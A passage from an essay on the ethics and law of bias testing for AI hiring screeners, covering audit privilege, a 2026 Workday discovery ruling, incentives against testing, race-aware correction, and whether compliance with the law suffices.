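A developer that finds a disparity creates evidence that applicants might use against it. HR Law Watch's *AI in Workforce Decisions* (2026) warns employers that opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain their bias audits. An article in the National Law Review recommends starting every significant audit with a lawyer so that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, can protect the analysis. By contrast, Barnes & Thornburg's *The Dangers of Using AI in Hiring* tells employers to audit their tools before and during use and to document the results.

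This advice can affect who learns the results of bias testing, though none of it tells companies not to test. According to Duane Morris, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on 29 May 2026 that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The law firm Houston Harbaugh quotes Workday as saying that it gave access only to people who needed the results for that purpose.

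Privilege may encourage a nervous company to run a test it would otherwise avoid. But if the engineers never see the results, they cannot correct the screener. The ruling does not show that this happened at Workday, whose engineers may have run other tests or received instructions based on the privileged ones.

Nobody appears to have measured how many tests legal caution has prevented. A hypothetical example shows why the number could be large. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its screener has a serious disparity. Correcting the disparity would cost $200,000, while leaving it uncorrected would carry a 5% chance of losing a $2 million lawsuit. Testing for it would cost $30,000.

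expected cost of testing = $30,000 + 20% × $200,000 = $70,000

expected cost of not testing = 20% × 5% × $2,000,000 = $20,000

A developer that considered only its own costs would not test its system for disparities, even if a disparity kept thousands of applicants from getting interviews. It would seem to have even more reason not to test if the results could help applicants win lawsuits against it.

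Some legal rules, by contrast, encourage companies to test for bias. California's employment regulations make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in discrimination claims. A company that tested well and acted on the results would therefore be in a better position than one that avoided testing. Cooley's *How Employers Should Reshape AI Use as Laws Evolve* (2025) describes the regulations as "mandating" such testing, which probably overstates them.

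Fear of creating evidence does not morally excuse a developer from testing for disparities. A disparity harms applicants whether or not anyone measures it, and a developer that avoids looking because it expects to find one is more to blame than one that never suspected a problem. A lawyer can supervise the test as long as the engineers learn what they need to correct. The National Law Review article also suggests writing non-confidential summaries for regulators. A company could give customers something similar, though disclosing results may weaken the test's legal protection.

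### Where ethical and legal duties agree and diverge

Law and ethics often require the same thing. For example, a developer should not build in a secret age limit or use race to mark applicants down. The main difference is timing, since a court usually intervenes only after someone has been harmed, while a developer has a moral reason to prevent the harm.

Some conduct is lawful but wrong, such as selling many employers a screener that rejects graduates of one small college for no good reason. A developer cannot test how a screener treats every possible group, but with its customers' agreement it can count the applicants who were rejected by every employer they tried and look for a feature they share. It can also investigate any feature that strongly affects scores and has no plausible connection with the work.

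In a third kind of case, the morally better course may be legally risky. Race-aware correction is the clearest example. A developer should try the legally safer methods first. If only a riskier method would work, the developer should tell its customer, the employer, which would probably be the one sued. Quietly adding separate cut-offs for each race would expose customers to a risk they had not agreed to. The ACM code allows a member to break a rule for a compelling ethical reason but expects the member to accept responsibility, which a developer cannot do on its customers' behalf.

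Someone can break the law without being morally at fault. Suppose a small employer asks for test results before buying software to screen job applicants, and the software company gives it false ones. If the software has an unjustified disparate impact, the employer can still be liable under Title VII, although most of the blame belongs to the software company. The employer would deserve blame if it learned the truth and kept using the software.

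### Is complying with the law enough?

One can argue that a company should obey the law and leave further questions of fairness to elected legislators. Fairness often involves choosing between groups, and voters never asked a software company to make that choice. A company that spends more on fairness than the law requires may also lose customers to a cheaper rival.

This argument is strongest where the law has deliberately settled a disputed question, and weak where the law has a gap or nobody enforces it. The screener's effect on applicants stayed the same when the EEOC closed its disparate impact charges in 2025, and careless testing can still harm people after Colorado's repeal of its duty of care. A developer also cannot avoid choosing between groups by doing nothing, because every target and cut-off already favours some people over others.

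A company may adopt an ethics code to persuade legislators that it already polices itself, and so avoid regulation that affected people could enforce. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, defends codes of conduct partly because legislators were reluctant to act, but she does not oppose regulation. She combines codes with published impact statements and whistleblower protection, which would make it harder for a company to hide a breach of its code.

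Deng and colleagues found some support for the suspicion. Several of the studies they reviewed describe companies using fairness tools mainly for public relations, or acting ethically only when it suited the business. They found less evidence that companies adopt codes specifically to prevent legislation. They also warn that legal duties can produce "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork without changing its decisions. In employment law, courts have sometimes accepted such procedures as evidence of diligence.

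The same review suggests that ethics and regulation work better together. Practitioners often used existing or expected laws to persuade managers to pay for fairness work, so staff who take their duties seriously have reason to welcome regulation. A company that publishes a code while lobbying against any binding version of it invites suspicion. It would be more convincing if it let outsiders check its results by group and could point to a sale it had refused or a release it had delayed because of those results.
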